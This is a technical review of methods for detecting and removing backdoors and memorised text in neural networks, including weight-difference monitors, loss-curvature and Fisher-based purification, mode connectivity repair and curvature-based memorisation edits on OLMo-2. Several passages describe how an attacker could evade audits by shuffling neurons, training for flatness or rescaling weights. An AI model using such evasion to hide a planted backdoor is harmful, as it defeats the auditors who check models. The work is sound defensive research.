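$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

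If the next matrix has its columns swapped to match, the two models behave identically. Yet the difference has an overall size of 3.2, larger than the reference matrix's 2.2. Two models trained from different random starting weights generally differ in this way and in others. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an attacker could also shuffle a model deliberately to defeat their monitor. The large difference would reveal the shuffling, but the auditor would still have to undo it to look for the backdoor.

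Weight analysis is unreliable without a reference model, as the monitor's uneven results showed when it had only the suspect model's weights. Khilar quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available". A meta-classifier needs no single reference model, but the one Yan and colleagues tested needed 100 example models. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, each example would probably require a full pretraining run.

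### Several stages of training

Developers commonly train a chat model in stages: pretraining, then instruction tuning, then training on human preferences. Another company may then fine-tune it. When an auditor subtracts a reference model's weights, the difference contains only the changes made after that reference. If the poison entered during instruction tuning and a hospital later fine-tuned the model on medical text, subtracting the instruction-tuned model would cancel out the poison, while subtracting the pretrained model would keep it. Subtracting the oldest version the auditor trusts is therefore safer, even though the difference then includes more changes from clean training.

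Recent training can remain detectable even when clean training makes up more of the update. Minder and colleagues repeated their comparison for five sets of false facts on each of two models, using the original pretrained model as the reference instead of the chat model. The trace was weaker, but the agent did about as well as before. The monitor's success on the models from poisoned reinforcement learning also suggests this, since that update covered several stages of training too.

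The effect of clean training after the poison is harder to predict. To test whether the backdoor itself survives, Souly and colleagues trained a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from near 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic instruction and safety training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

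A backdoor and its trace in the weights can also fade at different speeds. In one of Khilar's Qwen models, the trace outlasted the backdoor. It would be worse for an auditor if later training hid the trace while the backdoor still worked. None of these experiments tests a weight-reading method on a backdoor that was planted in pretraining and then went through the full training of a chat model.

### Merged and quantised weights

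When a publisher has merged an adapter into the base model, subtracting the exact base weights recovers the product $BA$, apart from rounding errors, so most spectral statistics still apply. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also uses the ratio of the size of $B$ to that of $A$, which the merged weights do not determine, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ gives the same product.

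People also merge models by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. If one of five is poisoned, averaging cuts the weight change caused by the poison to a fifth of its size, while any changes that all five share stay the same size. The backdoor may stop working, but if it survives, its trace will probably be much harder to find.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. The gaps between these values can be much larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the scanned matrices by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their overall size. Suppose a typical weight has size 1 and fine-tuning changes it by 0.001. An 8-bit format with 256 evenly spaced values from −4 to 4 has steps of about 0.031. If the auditor rounds the base model in the same way before subtracting it, about 97 weights in 100 will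 show no change. The other three will change by a full step, about 30 times the true change.

These jumps are right on average, but they add noise about 5.6 times as large as the update, so any statistic based on the update's total size would mostly measure rounding. A strong direction could still stand out, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, random noise puts only about 3% of its overall size into its strongest direction, so a backdoor direction would need roughly 18% of the update's overall size to stand out from 8-bit rounding. With 16 values instead of 256, as in a simple 4-bit format, it would need about 72%. Practical formats reduce the error by scaling small groups of weights separately. Khilar trained models in 32-bit precision, and Zhong and Raghunathan ran theirs in 16-bit, so their results do not show how either method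 performs on 8-bit or 4-bit models.

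## Does a backdoor change the shape of the loss landscape?

An auditor without a reference model cannot compute a weight difference but can still measure how sharply the loss rises around the suspect model's weights. If backdoored models had unusually high curvature, this measurement could reveal a backdoor planted at any stage of training. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) claim that backdoored models end up in sharper minima than clean ones because they have to learn two kinds of data, ordinary and triggered.

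Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the trigger is a patch or a faint pattern and the payload is a wrong label. Most of it also concerns removing a known backdoor rather than detecting an unknown one.

### The evidence for sharper minima

Karim and colleagues trained a standard image network on clean and poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during training for four attacks and a clean model. The gap between the backdoored models and the clean one became clear late in training, after clean accuracy and attack success had levelled off. Across eight attacks, the fully trained backdoored models had largest eigenvalues between 514 and 718.

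Their explanation is that a small group of weights links the trigger to the attacker's label. A slight change to those weights breaks the link, and the model recognises the object in the picture again, so the loss on triggered images changes abruptly. Recognising ordinary images depends on many weights, so the loss on clean images changes more gently.

They also offer a theorem comparing upper limits on how fast the gradient can change for clean and for triggered images. But the claim still depends on the measurements, because the proof takes its key inequality from the verbal argument above, and a higher limit on curvature across the whole surface doesn't show that curvature is higher at the trained model.

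Those measurements need the trigger because, according to the paper's appendix, the loss covers both clean and triggered training images, all with their true labels. An auditor who had the triggered images could run the model on them and see the payload. The backdoored model is also not at a minimum of this surface, because it gives triggered images the attacker's label and so has a high loss on them. The paper's introduction makes a different claim, that the minima are sharper with respect to clean data.

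A conflict between triggers and true labels can't be the whole explanation, because two of the eight attacks don't fit it well. They add the trigger only to training images that already belong to the attacker's class, so every training label is correct and the measured loss should be the ordinary training loss. Yet of the eight models, one of these two had the highest eigenvalue and the other had the lowest.

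A better control would be a model trained on the same triggered images with their true labels, like Khilar's honest twin. Karim and colleagues predict that such a model would be clean and robust, but they don't report its curvature. A model trained on random wrong labels would show whether learning any set of exceptions affects curvature in the same way. The backdoored models were also less accurate on clean images (88.6% to 94.1%, compared with 95.2%), which could affect curvature. The study gives no false-positive rate.

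### Flattening a model to remove its backdoor

If a backdoor depends on a sharp minimum, moving the model to a flatter one should remove it. Karim and colleagues fine-tune the suspect model on about 500 clean images to minimise

$$L(\theta) + \eta_F \operatorname{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2} \sum_i \bar F_{i}\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, whose trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the model's log-probabilities. This trace replaces the trace of the Hessian, which would take too long to compute at every step. The last term limits damage to clean accuracy by penalising changes to each weight $\theta_i$ from its starting value $\bar\theta_i$, with a larger penalty for weights that matter more on clean images, as measured by $\bar F_i$.

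For four attacks, the largest eigenvalue fell from between 564 and 716 to below 3, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 3%. But flattening may not explain most of the drop in attack success. Without the $\operatorname{Tr}(F)$ term, the same procedure still cut the average success rate across eight attacks to 4.6%, compared with 1.5% when the term was included. Measuring how far the procedure flattens a clean model would also help, since a similar fall there would mean that the change in curvature has little to do with backdoors.

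Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found a much larger benefit. At each step, their method finds a small change to the weights that raises the clean loss as much as possible, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights where the loss stays low for some distance around them. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 95.7% before fine-tuning, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning.

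The two papers report different results for plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack, which mixes a faint picture into each poisoned image. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 4.8% in Karim and colleagues' experiments and 88.0% in Zhu and colleagues'. Both used the same type of network, 10% poison and 1% of the clean data, so some other detail of the attack or the training must differ. That detail affects the success rate more than the choice between plain and sharpness-aware fine-tuning does in Karim's experiments.

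Zhu and colleagues also offer another explanation for their method's success. The neurons most involved in a backdoor tended to have large weights, which the method changes more than small ones. The method may therefore work by shrinking those weights, with flatness as a side effect.

A fairly flat loss landscape would not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can also train for flatness. When Karim and colleagues added their sharpness penalty to the attacker's training, the backdoor still worked on 95.9% of triggered images at the lightest setting and 76.0% at the heaviest. Clean accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point.

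### A low-loss path between two models

Mode connectivity is the finding that a curve of low loss often joins two separately trained networks, even when the loss is high on the straight line between them. A model with two weights shows how this works. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and it should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is

$$L = (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

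The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them is (1.25, 1.25), where the product is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32. A Bézier curve can avoid this ridge by bending towards a third point:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_C + t^2\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two models, $\theta_C$ is the control point, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. With the control point at (0.75, 0.75), the curve passes through (1, 1) at its midpoint, where the loss is zero. At $t = 0.25$ it passes through (1.44, 0.69), where the loss is about 0.0001.

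For a real network, the defender finds the control point $\theta_C$ by training, with the two end models held fixed. At each step, the defender picks a random $t$, measures the clean loss of the model at that point on the curve, and adjusts $\theta_C$ to lower it.

Zhao and colleagues proposed mode connectivity repair in 2020. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the defender connects the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned copy with a curve trained only on clean data, then takes a model from along that curve. The defender hopes this model will have lost the backdoor. This often fails because the two ends are so close together that every model between them also has the backdoor.

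Peng and colleagues therefore move one end of the curve much further away. They reorder the neurons in a copy of the backdoored model, which changes the arrangement of its weights but not its behaviour, and choose the order that makes the two models' internal features match as badly as possible. Both ends of the new curve have a working backdoor, but training keeps only the loss on clean images low in the middle, so the loss on triggered images rises there.

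Clean accuracy also drops at $t = 0.4$, so the defender reorders that model's neurons to match the original again and trains a second curve between the two. A model on this curve is more accurate on clean images and still has a high loss on triggered images. The full method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), repeats this three times with a little fine-tuning in between.

The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, on CIFAR-10.

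| Attack and poisoned share | No defence | Mode connectivity repair | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, 5% | 92.6% / 88.7% | 92.2% / 7.6% | 92.2% / 3.5% | 89.2% / 1.9% |
| SSBA, 5% | 93.3% / 94.9% | 92.9% / 92.1% | 92.7% / 2.9% | 89.4% / 2.2% |
| Blended, 5% | 93.7% / 99.6% | 93.2% / 99.0% | 93.0% / 29.6% | 90.1% / 10.5% |
| SBL-BadNet, 5% | 90.8% / 93.5% | 92.3% / 91.8% | 92.2% / 60.0% | 91.0% / 1.1% |
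| SAPA, 1% | 94.0% / 100.0% | 93.8% / 100.0% | 93.1% / 79.8% | 90.4% / 7.4% |

BadNet stamps a small patch on the image, and SSBA adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image. SBL and SAPA belong to a newer group of attacks that aim for flatter loss landscapes or try to entangle the backdoor with ordinary features. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning does worst against these two, as one would expect if attackers can flatten the loss landscape around a backdoor.

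TSC removed every backdoor in the table, usually lowering clean accuracy by two to four points. On ImageNet100, a harder image set, the drop reached nine points for one version of the Blended attack. A defender who accepts that drop could treat every suspect model without knowing which ones are poisoned. But an auditor would not learn whether a model had a backdoor, because the difference appears only on triggered images. For SSBA, the models repaired with mode connectivity and sharpness-aware fine-tuning had almost the same clean accuracy (92.9% and 92.7%), but the backdoor worked 92.1% of the time in one and 2.9% in the other.

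### Sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled

The main objection to using sharpness as evidence is that models with identical behaviour can have very different curvature. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, so they compute the same function. Wherever the product is 1, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2w_2^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its trace is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The largest eigenvalue equals the trace at both points because the other eigenvalue is zero.

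In many language models, one can also multiply the MLP's up matrix by 10 and its down matrix by 0.1 without changing any output. An attacker could use such rescaling to lower a backdoored model's measured sharpness, or to make a clean model look suspicious.

One reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight. Zhu and colleagues use perturbations of this kind: a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. If the Hessian's entries are rescaled to match, the trace becomes

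$$w_1^2 \cdot 2w_2^2 + w_2^2 \cdot 2w_1^2 = 4(w_1 w_2)^2$$

This is 4 at both points, so the scaling no longer matters.

But other changes to the weights also leave the function the same. Suppose the model has two such pairs and its loss is $(w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 - 1)^2$. Rotating both $w$ and $v$ by 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), doesn't change the function. The ordinary trace stays at 4, but the weight-relative trace falls from 4 to 2. A LoRA adapter allows the same kind of rotation between $B$ and $A$. An auditor could convert every model to a standard form before measuring it, but would need to account for every function-preserving change the architecture allows.

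Another reply is that nobody rescaled the models in Karim's experiments. The models compared had the same architecture and training procedure, and training does not move arbitrarily between equivalent settings. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant, so a model that starts with equal weights never reaches (10, 0.1). This is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't help the auditor much, because it relies on a clean model trained in the same way, and curvature was appealing because it might work without a reference.

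### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function, offers a measure that does not depend on scale in this way. Take all the weight settings near a trained model $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be their volume. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and apart from logarithmic factors,

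$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For one weight with loss $a^2$, the volume is the length of the interval from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $a^4$, the length is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda = d/2$.

| Loss near the minimum | Curvatures | Local learning coefficient |
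|---|---|---|
| $a^2$, with $b$ having no effect | 2 and 0 | 0.5 |
| $50a^2$, with $b$ having no effect | 100 and 0 | 0.5 |
| $a^2 + b^4$ | 2 and 0 | 0.75 |

The coefficient depends on how many directions the loss constrains and how it constrains them, so making the valley 50 times as steep does not change it. The Hessian gives the same result for the first and third rows because $b^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum, but the coefficient is higher in the third row because the loss still limits $b$. In the two-weight model, the coefficient is 0.5 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

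Nobody can measure the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead sample weight settings near the trained model and see how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of data points and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, which controls how far the samples spread into regions of higher loss. The usual sampler takes a gradient step on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards $w^*$. For the loss $a^2$ with $n\beta = 1000$, the average rise in loss is 0.0005 if the pull is negligible, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct value of 0.5. For $50a^2$, the samples stay closer to the minimum, but the average rise in loss is the same.

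The estimate is less reliable than the theory. *Interpreting Complexity*, a post about using the coefficient to study what models have learned, notes that estimates change with the temperature and can be wrong if the sampling does not converge. The pull towards $w^*$ also depends on the ordinary distance between weights, so rescaling a model can change the estimate even when the true coefficient stays the same.

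The post applies the idea to single inputs by recording how much the loss on each rises during sampling. One experiment fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small language model, on simple children's stories and a few planted strings, such as a story opening followed by a long run of binary digits. The four planted strings scored from 270 to 364, and the seven ordinary passages listed with them scored 217 or less.

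The test did not have to find an unknown backdoor, because the experimenter supplied the planted strings. These were fixed passages to memorise, not a trigger that works on new inputs, and the post acknowledges that simpler methods could also detect such odd text. The losses before sampling are also puzzling. One planted string had a loss of 10.1. If that is an average per token, the model could hardly have memorised the string, because guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. The figure may be on a different scale.

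The experiment also scores inputs rather than whole models, so it does not show whether a poisoned model has a different coefficient from a clean one when the auditor has only clean text.

### Why clean data may reveal nothing

Suppose a model's output is $ax + bs$, where $x$ is the ordinary input and $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The correct output is always $x$. A clean model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a backdoored one has $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. On clean data with $x = 1$ and $s = 0$, the loss is $(a-1)^2$, which doesn't depend on $b$. The two models therefore have the same loss, curvature and local learning coefficient on this data.

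On a triggered input, the loss is $(a + b - 1)^2$, which is 0 for the clean model and 25 for the backdoored one. The curvature is still the same in both, so even an auditor who had the trigger could not detect this backdoor from curvature, though they could detect it from the loss.

Having the whole poisoned training set might not help much either. If a share $p$ of the data contains the trigger, the Hessian of the average loss is

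$$H = (1-p)\,H_{\text{clean}} + p\,H_{\text{triggered}}$$

In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, poisoned tokens made up 0.00016% of the training data, so curvature on them would have to be about 625,000 times as high as on clean tokens to contribute equally to the average. If an auditor has only clean data, the poisoned share $p$ is zero.

Real networks don't separate the trigger this neatly. The same weights process clean and triggered inputs, and a part of the network that detects the trigger may respond weakly to ordinary text. Training on poisoned data could also move shared weights to where even the clean loss has a different shape. So the loss on clean data could show indirect signs of the backdoor, but experiments would have to measure how strong they are.

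Zhu and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence that a backdoor does not strongly change the shape of the loss landscape. They measured the gradient of the clean loss for each neuron in the last convolutional layer of a model with the Blended backdoor. The gradients were all very small, and they were no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor. This measurement covers one attack, one layer and one batch of images, and it is of slope rather than curvature.

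Sharpness-aware fine-tuning removes many backdoors using only clean data, so updates guided by the clean loss can change the weights involved. But the method may work simply because it changes all large weights, so its success doesn't show that the clean loss can be used to identify the backdoor weights.

A direct test would measure curvature and the local learning coefficient on clean text alone, in pairs of language models that differ only in whether they learned the payload, and would repeat this over several random seeds. Curvature methods can detect memorised text more easily than backdoors, because an auditor who suspects that a passage was memorised can measure the loss on it.

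## Does loss curvature show which weights hold memorised data?

Merullo and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for memorised text without using a list of suspect passages. They estimated the loss curvature over a large sample of training text and found that memorised passages rely more than other text on directions in which the average loss is nearly flat. When they removed these directions from a language model, it stopped reciting most of its memorised passages.

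This seems to contradict earlier studies, which found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved.

### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Both findings can be true because they concern different losses. Suppose a model stores one text in one direction of its weights. The loss on that text has a curvature of 100 along this direction, which has no effect on the other 9,999 texts in a sample of 10,000. A second direction is used for a general skill and has a curvature of 1 on every text.

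| Direction | Curvature on the memorised text | Curvature on each other text | Average over 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores one text | 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Serves a general skill | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first direction is a hundred times as sharp as the second on the memorised text, but a hundredth as sharp on average across texts. Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of individual texts. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, but the kind of curvature they use is never negative, so it can't cancel.

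The evidence that memorised examples are sharp mostly concerns how the loss curves when the input changes, not when the weights change. Two of the main studies that Merullo and colleagues cite measured this input curvature. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses it, in models that generate images. In one comparison, a model trained on 1,024 images had higher curvature and memorised more than a model trained without the ten most memorised images.

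Even for a single memorised text, the loss may be fairly flat with respect to the weights. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one a probability $p$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. So when the model predicts a text almost with certainty, the loss on that text has high curvature only if small changes to the weights change the token scores a lot. Merullo and colleagues studied many texts together, so their results don't show whether memorising directions are flat because few texts use them or because the model is very confident about those texts.

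### Estimating the curvature of a weight matrix

A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. K-FAC's two smaller matrices have about 34 million entries in total.

Suppose the weight matrix $W$ receives an activation vector $a$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is then $g_i a_j$. The Fisher information matrix, which again stands in for the Hessian, contains the average products of such gradients. K-FAC splits each average into two:

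$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]$$

In matrix form, this is

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies every entry of $A$. Merullo and colleagues calculated $G$ and $A$ from about 20 million tokens of text. They say they sampled the next token from the model's own predictions to get the gradients, so the method needs text but no labels.

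K-FAC assumes that layers are independent of one another and that the activations entering a layer are independent of the gradients at its output (*AI Engram*, 2026). The second assumption is doubtful for memorised text, where a rare input may produce both a large activation and a large gradient. Suppose that $a$ and $g$ are both 10 on one text in 100 and 0 on the rest. The true average of $g^2a^2$ is 10,000/100 = 100, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $g^2$ by the average of $a^2$, which gives 1 × 1 = 1.

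In this example, K-FAC underestimates the curvature of a narrow direction by a factor of 100. For a direction that only one text in 10,000 uses, the factor would be 10,000. Some of the flatness that Merullo and colleagues found may therefore come from the approximation. If so, the error helps their method by pushing narrow directions further down the ranking.

### Removing the flat components

Each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is a direction in the matrix's input, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the activations vary along it. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ is a direction in the output, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. One eigenvector from each matrix makes a component, $u_i v_j^\top$, which maps input along $v_j$ to output along $u_i$. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$.

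The method rewrites the weight matrix as a sum of these components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C = U_G^\top W U_A$$

The columns of $U_G$ and $U_A$ are the eigenvectors. This step re-expresses the matrix without changing it. Merullo and colleagues then rank the components by $\lambda_i \mu_j$, keep enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, set the coefficients of the rest to zero, and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

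Suppose the eigenvalues of $G$ are 10 and 1, and those of $A$ are 5 and 0.2. The four components then have curvatures of 50, 5, 2 and 0.2, for a total of 57.2. The first accounts for 87% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps it and removes the other three. A threshold of 90% keeps the first two. Curvature is usually concentrated like this, so keeping 60% of it can mean discarding most of the components.

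The ranking ignores $C_{ij}$, which is how much of each component the matrix contains. Near a minimum, removing a component raises the loss by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$, so a flat component with a large coefficient can matter more than a sharp one with a small one. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to reproduce the work on a smaller model, includes a version that ranks components by $\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$. But its documentation lists only the results expected from the original paper, so it isn't yet a replication.

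### Results on OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues used OLMo-2, whose training data are public. They collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, predicts the next 48 exactly. They then compared how strongly memorised and other text activated directions in different parts of the curvature ranking. At the MLP input in layer 22 of the 7B model, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly, and in the bands between, the balance shifted towards other text as curvature increased.

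They next edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They compared this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, a supervised method, learns from known memorised passages which MLP weights to switch off. The SVD edit removes the components of a matrix with the smallest singular values. One test used memorised passages from the same corpus that had not been used to train or tune the edits. The other used famous quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each.

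| Model and edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, none | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
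| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The curvature edit carried over to the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet did. Part of that gap could arise because the quotations were shorter than the passages. If an edited model had a 94% chance of getting each token right, it would complete 5% of the 48-token passages but 61% of the eight-token quotations, which is close to BalancedSubnet's results. However, in another experiment, BalancedSubnet's edited model matched an average of only 4.6 tokens of a memorised passage, which suggests that it usually stops reciting much sooner than a 94% chance per token would imply. If 6% of the passages continued correctly for all 48 tokens, they would account for 2.9 of the 4.6, so most of the others must have failed almost immediately. BalancedSubnet therefore seems to suppress the kind of text it trained on more than quotations.

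All three edits also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The rise in perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 is an increase of 0.18 in average loss per token. The curvature edit led to lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet on the 7B model but higher perplexity on the 1B model, so the advantage that Merullo and colleagues claim holds only for the 7B model.

The edit did not delete every memorised passage. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the average match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3, and they expect further training to bring some memorised text back. The edited 7B model also still recited the start of the US Constitution's preamble, though it no longer recited the opening of the first Harry Potter book or the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. This may be because the Constitution appears especially often in the training data. In the earlier example, a text that made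 up one in 100 of the sample would give its direction an average curvature of 1, the same as the general skill. An edit that removes flat directions may therefore miss the most repeated texts, which models are especially likely to memorise. However, a few sample outputs are weak evidence for this.

### Images with random labels

Random labels are a cleaner test, because a model can't predict them from any general rule. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image classifier with 86 million weights, on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. They applied the edit to the MLPs in its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

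| Edit | Random labels reproduced | True labels given to the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This is the best evidence that flat directions hold memorised information. General damage could explain why the model lost the random labels, but not why it recovered most of the true labels and became more accurate on new images. A model trained without random labels was 77.2% accurate, so the edit closed nearly half the gap between that model and the unedited one.

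Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using exact Fisher matrices for each layer instead of K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a small image network until it classified every training image correctly. They kept only the sharpest directions in one layer at a time. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, the network was almost as accurate as before on ordinary images but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. So the separation doesn't depend entirely on K-FAC's errors. But in the last layer, accuracy on ordinary and noise images rose together as they kept more directions, and no cut-off separated the two.

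They also tested whether each memorised example has its own sharp direction. When they removed the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image, accuracy on the full set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The noise images therefore shared directions, perhaps because they looked alike.

In a network trained on photographs with 10% wrong labels, removing the nine sharpest directions for one mislabelled image left accuracy on the whole mislabelled set at 99.8%, as the averaging explanation predicts. But in the first layer, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in the same proportion to sharp and flat directions. If the network used flat directions mainly for individual exceptions, the mislabelled images should have contributed more to them. So averaging probably explains only part of the effect.

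### What else do flat directions hold?

An edit that removed only memorised text would not affect a language model's other abilities. The table shows the 7B model's percentage scores on several benchmarks.

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
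| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The edit damaged arithmetic most. In one example, the edited model set up a word problem exactly as the original had, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Long answers give a damaged model more chances to make a mistake, but that can't fully explain the damage, because the model became slightly better at Boolean expressions, which it also works through step by step.

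Factual recall fell more for rarer kinds of fact. Merullo and colleagues put 26 kinds of fact in rough order of how often they occur in training text. Accuracy fell by a few points at most on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but by 78% of its original value on company chief executives, one of the rarest.

This result is expected because curvature is averaged over the sampled texts. A direction that serves one rare fact affects few of those texts, just like a direction that stores one passage. But the fact is still useful, and the model can use it in sentences it has never seen. Arithmetic may be similar if the model has a separate direction for each narrow range of sums. Or the model may have learned a general method of addition that it doesn't need for most text. Merullo and colleagues say their results can't distinguish the two. In either case, a flat direction is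 one that the model rarely needs for the sampled text, and it can hold things other than memorised text.

Two methods for changing models use flat directions for this reason. *CrispEdit* (2026) adds new information in directions that K-FAC rates as flat, to preserve the model's existing abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) trains mathematical reasoning and code generation in such directions. A model trained this way would have general skills in the directions where one would search for memorised text.

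Bernstein and colleagues show with a simple linear model why useful information can be hard to separate from memorised noise. The model learns from some informative features and from $d$ random ones, which act like a barcode for each example and let the model fit wrong labels. Each barcode feature has a variance of 1. With $n$ training examples and $r$ informative features, an informative feature stands out from the barcode only if its variance exceeds

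$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

With 100 barcode features and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with a variance of 1.3 is stronger than any single barcode feature, but it mixes with them, so removing the weak directions also removes part of it. When few labels are wrong, the linear model does best with every direction kept.

### Would other kinds of damage stop recitation too?

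The SVD edit performed almost as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model, although it uses only the weights to choose what to remove. It left fewer training passages intact and had slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit left fewer quotations intact (16.1% against 17.5%), but the difference is about seven quotations out of 512 and could be chance. The curvature edit did better when near-exact matches also counted (23.8% against 30.4%), and its advantage on quotations was larger on the 1B model.

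Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's small singular values may happen to coincide with its flat directions, but they didn't test this directly. Alternatively, many ways of weakening a model could stop exact recitation, because it requires a long run of correct tokens. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads from Pythia models and GPT-2-XL also suppresses verbatim recitation, even though these heads are separate from the MLP matrices that Merullo and colleagues edited.

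A useful control would remove randomly chosen components from the same three layers until perplexity reached 22.8, then measure how many passages the model still recited. If it recited almost none, the low score of 3.4% would be weak evidence about curvature. The random-label results make this outcome less likely, because random damage is unlikely to improve accuracy. But those results come from a different kind of model and memorisation.

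### Could an auditor use the flat directions?

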